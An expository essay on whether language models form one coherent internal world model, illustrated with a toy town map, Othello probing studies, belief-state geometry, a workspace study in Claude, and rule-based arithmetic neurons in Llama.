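# Whether a language model builds one coherent internal understanding of a whole dataset, and how to test it

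## What it means to understand a whole dataset coherently

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of writing to predict text. Once trained, it can answer questions about subjects such as chess, chemistry or the streets of Paris. It could work out all its answers about a subject from one internal structure, something like a map. Or it could use many separate mechanisms, each good for a few cases, whose answers happen to agree in every case anyone has checked. A model is coherent if it uses one consistent internal structure across a data distribution, so that it treats equivalent cases alike and distinguishes different ones. The data distribution is the full range of inputs on which someone trains or tests the model, together with how often each kind occurs.

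Language researchers split almost evenly in a 2022 survey, cited in the essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Part of the disagreement is about what the words mean. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, report heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about.

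### From text to prediction

The program that runs a language model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe the stack as a running sum, in which each layer reads the current state, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

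$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list of numbers after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is what that layer computes. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities. To write a sentence, the program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

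Activations are the numbers that pass through the layers, and they change with every input. The weights are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can score or switch off. It may be an attention head, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones; an MLP block, which works on each token's list of numbers separately; or a single neuron.

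Researchers can read a model's activations or change them. To read them, they run the model on many inputs, record the activations at some layer, and train a probe, which is a small, usually linear model, to predict a quantity of interest from the recordings. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations carry that information. But a probe with enough capacity may compute the quantity itself instead of finding it in the activations, and even a linear probe may find information that the rest of the network doesn't use.

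Researchers can interfere with a model through ablation, which means switching a component off, or replacing its activity with something uninformative, and watching the output. Activation patching is a finer version. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and on "The Colosseum is in", then copies one component's activity from the Eiffel run into the Colosseum run and checks how much of the probability of "Paris" this restores. If "Paris" has probability 0.9 in the Eiffel run, 0.1 in the Colosseum run and 0.7 after the patch, the component has restored (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 75%, of the difference. A circuit is a small set of components, with their connections, that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour. Its faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when they ablate everything else.

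### Three kinds of attribution

An attribution is a score for how much something contributed to an output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of attribution, written as $\phi_i(x)$ for part $i$ of the input $x$, $\gamma_k(x)$ for internal component $k$, and $\psi_j(x)$ for training example $j$.

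In the "Paris" example, input attribution measures how much the word "Eiffel" contributed to the answer. The crudest method is to mask the word and see how far the probability of "Paris" falls. Component attribution measures the contribution of a part of the model, such as an attention head, by ablating or patching it. Training-data attribution traces the answer to the documents from which the model learned the fact. The textbook method is to leave out one document, retrain the model and compare the results, but this takes too much computation to repeat for every document in a large collection. Researchers therefore estimate the effect from gradients, which measure how fast the model's error changes with small changes in its weights.

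Zhang and colleagues argue that the three kinds of attribution share their techniques (perturbations, gradients and linear approximations) and differ mainly in where researchers apply them. They seem right about the techniques, but the three scores can still disagree about coherence. A model may answer two questions using the same words of the input but different components, or using the same components even though it learned the answers from unrelated documents.

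Redundancy can make all three misleading. If two training documents state the same fact, both score near zero because removing either one alone changes almost nothing, even though removing both would remove the fact. The same can happen with two attention heads that do the same job.

Each score also applies to only one output. To learn about a dataset, a researcher has to collect scores for many outputs in an attribution matrix, with one row per example and one column per component. Measuring the overlap between rows can then provide evidence about whether the examples share a mechanism.

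### Decodable, coherent, used

People who say that a model "has a world model" may mean that a probe can decode facts about the domain from the model's activations, that the model treats the domain coherently, or that the model uses its representation of the domain to produce its output.

Li and colleagues give the claim about decoding an exact form. There is a world $W$ and a process $\alpha$ that turns its states into inputs, as a camera turns a room into pixels. The network computes its output in two stages, $f = f_2 \circ f_1$, with the activations $Z$ in between. The activations contain a world model $M$ if some simple function $g$ reads it off them correctly:

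$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi_1(w)$$

On the right, $\varphi_1$ is a simple function that maps a state $w$ of the world to its simplified description in $M$. A probe's reading of the activations must match the description an observer of the world would give. Li and colleagues add that the network has *learned* this model only if no equally simple function can recover $M$ from the raw input. Statistics on which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear picture of geography, so finding the coordinates of cities in a language model's activations does not by itself show that the network has learned a model of geography.

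Failure to decode information from a network is just as hard to interpret. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses deep linear networks that compute exactly the same function with different hidden representations, and these differences change what a linear probe can read from them.

Decoding a map from a model's activations also doesn't show that the model uses it. If one half of the activations held a perfect map and the later layers read only the other half, a probe could find the map even though it had no effect on the output. Evidence of use comes from changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. Li and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked the reviewer's mood. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held that neuron at zero and positive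 text when they held it at one.

A representation can pass both tests, being decodable and in use, and still not be coherent. It may work in only part of the domain, which Li and colleagues call a local world model, and the network may mix it with unrelated rules of thumb. A network could also have two half-maps that each pass both tests but contradict each other where they meet.

Van Duijn and colleagues separate a weak sense of "having a world model" from a strong one. The weak sense, which is much easier to find evidence for, requires only that a probe can recover the domain's current state from the network's activations. The strong sense also requires the world model to be coherent, by which they mean one consistent model instead of many local fragments. The network must also causally use this model, and the model must support generalisation to new situations.

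### Four marks of coherence

To test for coherence one needs signs that an experimenter can check. Four will serve:

1. The model treats equivalent cases alike. Two inputs are equivalent when they leave the domain in the same state, so that whatever may follow one may follow the other.
2. The model keeps different cases apart.
3. The same mechanism serves cases of the same kind.
4. A change in one belief reaches whatever depends on it, where a belief is simply something that the model's answers take to be true.

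Whether a model treats equivalent cases alike and whether it separates different ones must be tested together, because a model that gives every input the same answer passes the first test and a model that handles every input as unique passes the second. Both tests need only inputs and outputs. Testing whether one mechanism serves many cases requires access to the model's weights, which, as van Duijn and colleagues note, limits most such research to small models and narrow tasks. How far a change spreads can be seen in the model's behaviour, but only after someone has taught the model something new or edited it.

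Philosophers have proposed similar requirements. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets conditions for calling an internal representation a belief. A sentence and its paraphrase should get the same verdict, one way of reading off truth should work across subjects, and the model should use the representation. The paper leaves out rules for how beliefs should change over time, because philosophers agree less about those than about consistency at a single moment. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) goes further and claims that in a unified body of knowledge, evidence for one part supports the others because a shared structure connects them. On that account, how a change spreads from one part to the others is close to central to understanding. All four marks come in degrees, and people would not score perfectly on them either.

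Accuracy is missing from the list on purpose. A model with one wrong map, applied everywhere, is coherent and mistaken.

### A town of six intersections

Take a town with six intersections and seven two-way streets, with north at the top:

```
A --- B --- C
|     |     |
D --- E --- F
```

A trip has a start, a destination and a list of moves. For example, the moves from A to F might be "east, south, east". There are 6 × 5 = 30 possible pairs of start and destination, and the training data contain one route for each. The town's drivers always take a shortest route, and where they have a choice they take the street between B and E.

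One model has stored the map, which consists of the seven streets, and a procedure that searches them for a shortest path, with the drivers' preference for B–E built in. The other has stored the thirty routes, each under its start and destination, and replays them. The two models give identical answers on all thirty trips, so testing them on trips drawn from the data distribution would not reveal a difference.

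Two cars are partway through a trip from A to F. One has gone east and then south, the other south and then east, so both are at E and should go east next. The map model works out where each car is and outputs "east" for both. The route model's stored route from A to F begins "east, south", so it continues the first trip correctly, but "south, east" matches nothing it has stored. Researchers have run a much larger test of the same kind on models trained on New York taxi rides.

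An engineer might patch the route model to ignore the moves so far and give the third move of the stored route, which is "east". That works for the car at E, but a car that has gone east twice is at C, where no street leads east. The model now treats two different places as the same. A better patch finds the car's current intersection and looks up the stored route from there. With that patch, the route model treats equivalent cases alike and distinguishes different ones everywhere in town, but it still uses no internal map.

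Closing a street exposes this. Fourteen of the thirty routes run along B–E. When the council shuts it, the map model needs one deletion. It then finds new routes for all fourteen trips, twelve of them as short as before, while B to E and E to B now take three streets each. In the route model somebody corrects the entry for B to E, and the other thirteen stay wrong. With the better patch even the corrected trip fails: the new entry sends the car west to A, where the stored route to E sends it straight back to B. (Going round by C is no better, since the route from C to E also passes through B.)

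The models differ just as clearly on the inside. Removing the street B–E from the map model's store changes its answers to fourteen trips at once, while removing one entry from the unpatched route model makes only one trip fail.

The whole map can still be recovered from the route model. Each trip between neighbours is stored as a single move, and together these trips give all seven streets in both directions. An outsider could use them to draw the town while the model went on sending cars into the closed street. The car's position is also easy to decode. Its column is the starting column plus the number of moves east minus the number west, which is a linear function of the input, so a linear probe would recover it from any network that merely passed the moves along. Li and colleagues exclude this case by requiring that the world model be learned.

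### The same gap in real networks

The town example is contrived, but trained networks can also behave identically while working differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour. Both draw the same skull, so their outputs match on every input. One came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and changes to its weights mostly leave the skull symmetrical. The other learned through standard training to copy the finished picture. It builds the left and right halves separately until the last layer, and nearly any change to its weights breaks the symmetry.

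Each of these networks produces a single image, and the skull serves as an analogy for the authors' hypothesis that large language models resemble the fractured network. They also expect that if a model uses one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics, a better method learned in calculus will not improve its arithmetic in physics. This expectation applies more easily to language models than the image example does. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) likewise argues that a network's internal organisation determines how it can adapt later, whatever its present outputs.

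Behavioural tests provably cannot distinguish some pairs of systems. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) constructs a network of four noisy units with feedback loops and a chain without feedback loops that have the same input–output law at the delay tested. No number of input–output trials at that delay can distinguish them, even though φ, a measure of how far a system works as an integrated whole, is 0.28 bits for the network and zero for the chain. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Integration is a different property from coherence, but for both, internal recordings can reveal differences that behavioural tests miss. Incomplete recordings can also miss differences. With one of the four units unrecorded, mechanisms whose φ differs by up to 1.13 bits produce identical data.

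Ordinary test scores are even weaker evidence, because they average over individual predictions. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) followed twenty pairs of small networks with different training histories through a long period of shared training. At the end, their mean accuracies were 98.6% and 98.5%, but the two networks in a pair still disagreed on 2.74% of individual predictions, and their internal representations had not converged.

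### Which range a verdict covers

"The whole dataset" can mean the inputs or the domain they describe, and these differ whenever the inputs leave something out. If we remove the two trips between A and D from the town's data, none of the remaining twenty-eight routes uses the street between those intersections. A model can then reproduce every route whether or not its map contains that street. A map without the street is complete with respect to the inputs but not the town.

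A probe can mislead in the same way. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* describes how Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that told true statements from false ones with high accuracy. Their data included sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but no negated ones like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had learned to detect something that coincided with truth in the original data.

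The kind of question matters as well as the range of inputs. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a scale that the MIT professor Jacob Andreas proposed, which runs from a look-up table through a map and an orrery (a mechanical model of the planets in motion) to a full simulator. On this scale, the route model is a look-up table and the street list is a map. The council could not use either to predict how traffic would build up at A once B–E had closed.

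A tester also has to decide what counts as the model. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a language model connected to tools can keep an explicit map in a file and consult it. The world model then belongs to the combined system, and anyone can inspect the file. Good navigation by that system is not evidence that the network's activations contain a map.

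## The case for one shared internal model

The argument for coherence usually starts with storage. In the town of six intersections, a map saves little space, since there are seven streets and only thirty routes. But a square grid of 10,000 intersections has 19,800 streets and 99,990,000 pairs of start and destination. A model with room for a million entries could store the whole map in about 2% of that space, but it could memorize only about 1% of the routes. If training rewards a right answer on every route, the model does far better with the map and a way to search it than with memorized routes.

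People who hold this view expect the same of text. The rules of chess, for example, take far less space to store than all the games people have written down. A network with limited capacity would therefore predict a large dataset best by learning the process that generated it, and would end up using one structure for all the cases. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, said in a 2023 interview that predicting the next token well "means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it.

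Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, quote Sutskever and call the intuition natural but not formal. Their version draws on computational mechanics, a theory of what a predictor has to remember. Two pasts can make the same next token likely but differ in what they make likely ten tokens later. A predictor that discards this difference will make worse predictions when it reaches those later tokens. So the best possible predictor keeps everything about the past that bears on any part of the future, even if it is trained only to predict the next token. The proof covers networks that carry a running memory from token to token. For transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, Shai and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis.

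This argument establishes only half of coherence, because the best predictor must keep different cases apart but need not treat equivalent cases alike. It could represent the same state in two different codes and still predict perfectly. The only reason to avoid a second code is that it uses capacity, and in a small domain it uses little. Training may also miss the more compact solution, as it did with the network that drew the two halves of a skull separately.

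### Othello from lists of moves

Experiments on whether networks do recover the process began with *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which used the board game Othello. Two players place discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs on the far side of the board, so working out the position from a list of moves takes real computation.

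Researchers trained an eight-layer network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, and the data did not indicate that the squares form a grid or that discs have colours. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any games that open on C5, one of the four possible openings, and its error rate was 0.02%.

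They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Adding one layer to the probes cut the error to 1.7%. The same probes had an error near 26% on an untrained network, so the probes alone can't account for the low error.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses this board by changing it. They picked a disc, adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output changed to the disc's other colour, and let the remaining layers run. Then they compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, against 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, they altered the board to a position that no legal game can reach, and the average was 0.06, against 2.59. No training game could have supplied the right moves for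 those positions, so a stored list of continuations can't explain the result.

In The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023), Kenneth Li compares the network to a crow that has listened to Othello games through a window and calls out legal moves. The homeowner finds seeds on the windowsill arranged to match the current board. When a prankster rearranges them, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

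The quality of the map depended on the training data. A second network, trained on a far smaller set of championship games, predicted illegal moves in 5.17% of positions, and the best probe misclassified 9.4% of the board's squares.

### Mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong labels. The probes' failure had suggested that the network stored the board in some complicated form. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and it codes each disc as belonging to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours").

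Suppose one number in the activations is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". For a disc that stays black, this number alternates between +1 and −1 each turn. To recover the disc's colour, a probe would have to multiply the number by another that records whose turn it is, but a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum. Changing the labels from colours to "mine", "yours" and "empty" raised the best linear probe's accuracy from 75.0% to 99.6%.

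The "mine and yours" coding also means that one procedure for finding legal moves can serve both players. If every disc on a board changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal squares and the "mine and yours" description both stay the same. This is the kind of reuse we would expect from the storage argument.

Nanda and colleagues could now edit the board by adding a fixed direction to the activations at each layer. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit, and erasing one left 0.02, compared with 2.73. This is better evidence than the original edits because a single added vector is much less likely to produce the right answer by accident than a step-by-step search, which can push activations to any values that give the desired probe output.

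Nanda and colleagues also found that from about move 30, halfway through the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in the game, a cruder rule may be enough because most squares are full. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions here (0.112 errors against 1.988), so the network seems to use the board together with something else. They concluded that the board circuit "does not explain the entire model", and later researchers have gone further and described the network as a collection of heuristics.

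The original network is several years old and tiny by current standards. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the learned features to the board without supervision, and the features were very similar across models. The finding is therefore not limited to one small network, although these models were also trained on Othello moves.

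### Beliefs about a hidden state

An Othello player can work out the exact board from the moves. In most domains, though, the past leaves some doubt about the current state, so a predictor can at best assign probabilities to the possible states. Statisticians call such an assignment a belief, and Shai and colleagues use the word in this sense.

Their starting point is a hidden Markov process: a machine that moves between hidden states at random and emits a token at each step. One of their examples has three states and emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, over and over. An observer sees the digits but not where in the cycle the machine is. Write the belief as a row $\eta$ of probabilities, one for each hidden state. For each token $x$ there is a table $T^{(x)}$ whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a machine in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. After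 seeing $x$, the observer's new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The top line weighs each possible move by how well it explains the token, and the bottom line (where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones) rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. For the 0–1–random machine, the rule gives these beliefs about which digit comes next:

| Tokens seen | The fixed 0 | The fixed 1 | The random digit |
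|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows are equivalent cases, since different pasts lead to the same belief and therefore to the same probabilities for later digits. The pasts "1, 0" and "0, 1" are different cases, even though the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after either. The second digit after "0, 1" is certain to be 0, while the second digit after "1, 0" is 0 only one time in four.

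Three probabilities that add up to one can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The set of points an observer's beliefs can reach is the belief-state geometry of the process. For the machine above, it consists of a few points. For another process, Mess3, no finite run of tokens reveals with certainty which of three states the machine is in, and the update rule spreads the beliefs over the triangle in a fractal pattern. One can compute this pattern from the process alone, without examining a neural network.

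Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict Mess3's tokens. They ran it on every possible input, recorded 64 numbers of activation $a$ for each, and used ordinary linear regression to fit a single map to the correct beliefs $b$:

$$b \approx W a + c$$

They plotted the map's output and saw the predicted fractal. It emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression sent every point to the middle of the triangle, so the procedure doesn't produce a fractal from just any activations.

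The network also keeps distinctions that aren't needed to predict the next token. A second process generates two random bits, then a third that depends on whether the first two match. There are 36 possible beliefs about the state of this process, and many of them give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations followed the distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the distances between next-token probabilities only loosely (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained the full geometry, which appeared only when the researchers joined the activations of all the layers.

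### Why the shape tests a whole distribution

A probe for one fact can succeed on the examples at hand and fail on others, as the truth probes did with negated sentences. The belief test is harder to pass by luck because the theory assigns a correct position to every input, including the rare ones, and a single $W$ and $c$ must map all of them correctly. Two inputs must therefore land in the same place exactly when they have the same belief. With three tokens and a context of ten, a map that takes only 64 numbers as input must work for all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 full-length inputs.

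Linearity has been found in trained networks, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the two-bit process perfectly, yet a linear map does not recover the beliefs from it.

Shai and colleagues' framework covers Othello as a special case, because each board fixes the possible futures and so the beliefs are boards. The full geometry needs roughly one dimension for each hidden state, and Othello has vastly more boards than the network's 512 dimensions. The board still fits because the network codes it square by square, and 64 squares with three labels each need at most 192 directions. Shai and colleagues expect some form of compression for language too, but they don't know what it would keep or discard. The storage argument can therefore also count against a shared model, since a network short of room may save space by giving up distinctions.

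### From toy networks to language models

A linear map doesn't show how a network computes its beliefs. The update rule processes tokens in order, whereas a transformer processes them in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 handles this difference. Its attention layer starts from the belief one would hold with no evidence and adds a separate correction for each earlier token. The token's identity determines the direction of the correction, towards one of the triangle's three corners. The correction's weight depends almost entirely on how far back the token is, and in one of the paper's networks it shrinks by a factor of about 0.55 per step. The sum only approximates the correct belief and produces a different fractal, which the MLP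 block that follows turns into the correct one.

In this network, the same mechanism handled every sequence, and the researchers could identify it and predict its weights from theory. But the network is very small, and the world it models has only three states.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to six open language models with up to nine billion weights, without training them. They prompted each model with 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of them designed for the study, and fitted linear maps from the activations to the belief states. At the best layer, the maps reached an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the process and the model. They also recovered information beyond the next-token probabilities in the cases where the theory says that beliefs contain it.

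The models' outputs were less impressive. Qwen3.5-9B, the model Balcells and colleagues examined most closely, typically predicted about as well as a predictor that looks only at the last three to five letters. They suggest that the output imperfectly reflects the information in the activations. They had also selected processes that the models predict well, so the results don't show how often a language model forms such beliefs about an arbitrary process.

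*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls it an open question whether ordinary text produces the same geometry for, say, the syntactic role of a word or the type of discourse. The paper uses sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, to find groups of features that form a triangle or its higher-dimensional counterpart. Prediction and intervention together supported reading the shape as a set of beliefs in only one group. The shape may also be curved. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that language models' beliefs about the mean and spread of a distribution lie on curved surfaces, and that straight-line edits to them have unintended side effects.

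The best-known result on natural subject matter comes from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), in which Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on the Llama 2 models to read the location of places and the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines. The spatial representation was shared across kinds of place, such as cities and landmarks, as one would expect of a single map. But this is weak evidence of a learned model, because word statistics already contain rough geography.

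### A shared workspace

All these studies begin with a domain whose structure the researchers know. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, instead looks inside Anthropic's Claude models for a format that many computations share. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers measured how small changes in the activations $h_\ell$ affect the final layer, at the same token and later ones, and averaged this over a thousand prompts:

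$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

$J_\ell$, combined with the matrix that scores the vocabulary, gives a direction for each token. Moving the activations along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token at some point. Around 25 of these directions are active at a time, and together they explain at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

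Several computations can use the same direction. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" activates the direction for "spider", though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped this direction for the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps made the appropriate new answer the model's top answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

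A shared workspace like this doesn't make its contents coherent. It can hold contradictory information, and some parts of the model may never read from it. One experiment in the paper comes close to the second case. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted.

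So the model has at least two usable records of the passage's language, and changing one doesn't affect everything that depends on the language. Normally both records come from the same text and presumably agree. Similarly, suppressing the workspace reduced accuracy to near zero on questions that need an unspoken intermediate step, but hardly affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions.

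### Present, used, and used alike

The main objection to this line of evidence is that a probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information or treat equal states alike. Interventions test whether the model uses the information, and the Othello studies provide the strongest evidence that it does. The average after the edit was 0.10 errors, so if each position where the edit did nothing still had 2.72 errors, those positions would make up less than 4% of the test. The workspace swaps also show that models use the information, though less uniformly.

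Shai and colleagues didn't intervene, and they say they haven't tested whether the network performs Bayesian updates. Gurnee and Tegmark's case rests mainly on probes. Balcells and colleagues did intervene, by replacing the part of the activations that their probes read. Predictions stayed about as good as before when they substituted the representation of the correct belief, but became much worse when they substituted that of an unrelated belief. However, the next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so editing the belief also edits them. The effect may come from that part of the edit alone, in which case it doesn't show that the models use the belief's information about later tokens.

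The second part of the objection is harder to answer. A network could code the state in one pair of directions for half its inputs and in another pair for the rest, leaving the unused pair at zero. A single linear map can add the two pairs together and read every state correctly. Testing on random held-out inputs doesn't reveal the split, because both halves appear in the fitting set. An edit along the probe's direction may not reveal it either, since the edit changes both codes at once. A better check is to fit the map on one kind of input and test it on another. Balcells and colleagues did a version of this with separate sequences, and the map still fit except in some processes of one family.

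A probe also doesn't reveal every difference between two inputs. If two orders of moves lead to the same Othello board, the probe may read identical boards from both while the later layers respond to some other difference between them. To test for this, researchers compare the model's predictions after different sequences that lead to the same state. They began doing this systematically in 2024, for Othello and other domains, and *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) repeats their warning that a model can pass the standard tests for a world model and still hold an incoherent state.

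## The case for many local mechanisms

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its prediction error, and the error is the same whether the right answers come from one general procedure or from thousands of rules for special cases. A rule that works for one kind of case lowers the error as soon as it forms, while a half-formed general procedure may not lower it at all. People who doubt that models are coherent therefore expect training to accumulate heuristics, simple rules that each work for only some cases. With enough of them, the model answers as though it understood the whole domain.

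Supporters of the local-mechanisms view also argue that the storage argument applies only to networks with too little capacity to store many separate rules. The Othello network has 25 million weights for a game with 60 playable squares. The 2024 research post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggests that a network this large for its task can memorise many rules, and that a smaller one might have to learn something more general.

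### How a language model adds

Arithmetic is a hard test for this view, because addition has a general procedure that children learn at school. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a procedure in Llama3-8B and three other language models, none of which had extra training in arithmetic. Their prompts were short, such as "226 − 68 =", and every number was a single token.

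Activation patching produced a circuit with an average faithfulness of 0.96. For addition, the circuit has only six attention heads, which copy the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign. The MLP blocks in the second half of the network then produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer in those blocks, roughly 1.5%, were enough, for a total of 3,200 neurons for each of the four operations.

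Nikankin and colleagues could examine these neurons one by one because an MLP block's output is a sum with one term per neuron:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_n a_n v_n$$

The activation $a_n$ changes with the input, while $v_n$ is a fixed list of numbers. Multiplying $v_n$ by the matrix that scores the vocabulary shows which answers the neuron makes more likely. For example, one neuron is active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range.

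The researchers drew up a list of rule types from the activation patterns. A rule may require that one of the numbers, or the result, lies in some range, leaves a certain remainder or contains certain digits. Another type requires the two numbers to be equal. To match a neuron with a rule, the researchers compared the $k$ prompts that satisfy the rule with the $k$ prompts that activated the neuron most strongly, and accepted the match if the two sets overlapped by 60%. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons implement at least one rule.

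The 60% threshold is strict for narrow rules and lax for broad ones. Only about one result in a hundred ends in 64, so an unrelated neuron would overlap with that rule by about 1%. But half of all numbers are even, so an unrelated neuron would overlap with the rule "the first number is even" by about 50%. Some of the 91% may therefore be weak matches, and the ablations are better evidence that the model relies on these rules.

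### 72 + 92

Nikankin and colleagues show four randomly chosen addition neurons from Llama3-8B, and three of them fit the sum 72 + 92. One responds to results that end in 64. Another responds when both numbers leave a remainder of 2 after division by 5, and a third when both are at most 100. Suppose that there is also an addition neuron for results between 150 and 180, like the one for subtraction, and that each rule gives one point to every answer it allows:

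| Rule | 64 | 154 | 164 | 264 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result ends in 64 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both numbers leave 2 after division by 5, so the result leaves 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both numbers are at most 100, so the result is at most 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

None of the rules singles out 164, but 164 has the highest total. Without the first rule, it would tie with 154. The real model adds many more contributions, which vary in size. Its neurons that respond to a single input number often pass information to later layers instead of directly raising the scores of answers.

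If the model works like this, removing one type of rule should lower accuracy on the sums it covers without bringing it to zero. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the prompts it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. For each prompt, they then switched off neurons whose rules applied to that particular calculation. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, a model with public training checkpoints, switching off 25 applicable neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined, so no separate procedure took over when the rules were gone.

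Llama3-8B's mistakes are also consistent with a sum of contributions from many neurons. Calculations it got wrong had, on average, more matching neurons than those it got right, but the neurons' combined contribution to the correct answer's score was slightly smaller.

### Addition as rotation

The account leaves a gap. A neuron can respond to sums that end in 64 only if earlier computation has supplied information about how the sum ends. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, offer a candidate for that computation. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the activations for a number $a$ roughly follow a formula made of a straight line and four circles:

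$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

The periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and $C$ is a matrix that the researchers fitted to the activations. Each circle is like a clock with $T$ hours. On the ten-hour clock, 72 and 92 are both at 2, and turning the hand forward another 2 hours gives 4, the last digit of the answer, 164. On the hundred-hour clock, turning the hand forward 92 hours from 72 passes the top once and stops at 64. Because 100 is a multiple of every period, all four clocks show the same positions for 64 and 164, and only the straight line, which records size, distinguishes them.

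To check that the models use this code, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's activations for the first number with the values the formula gives. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the actual activations and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A formula fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect.

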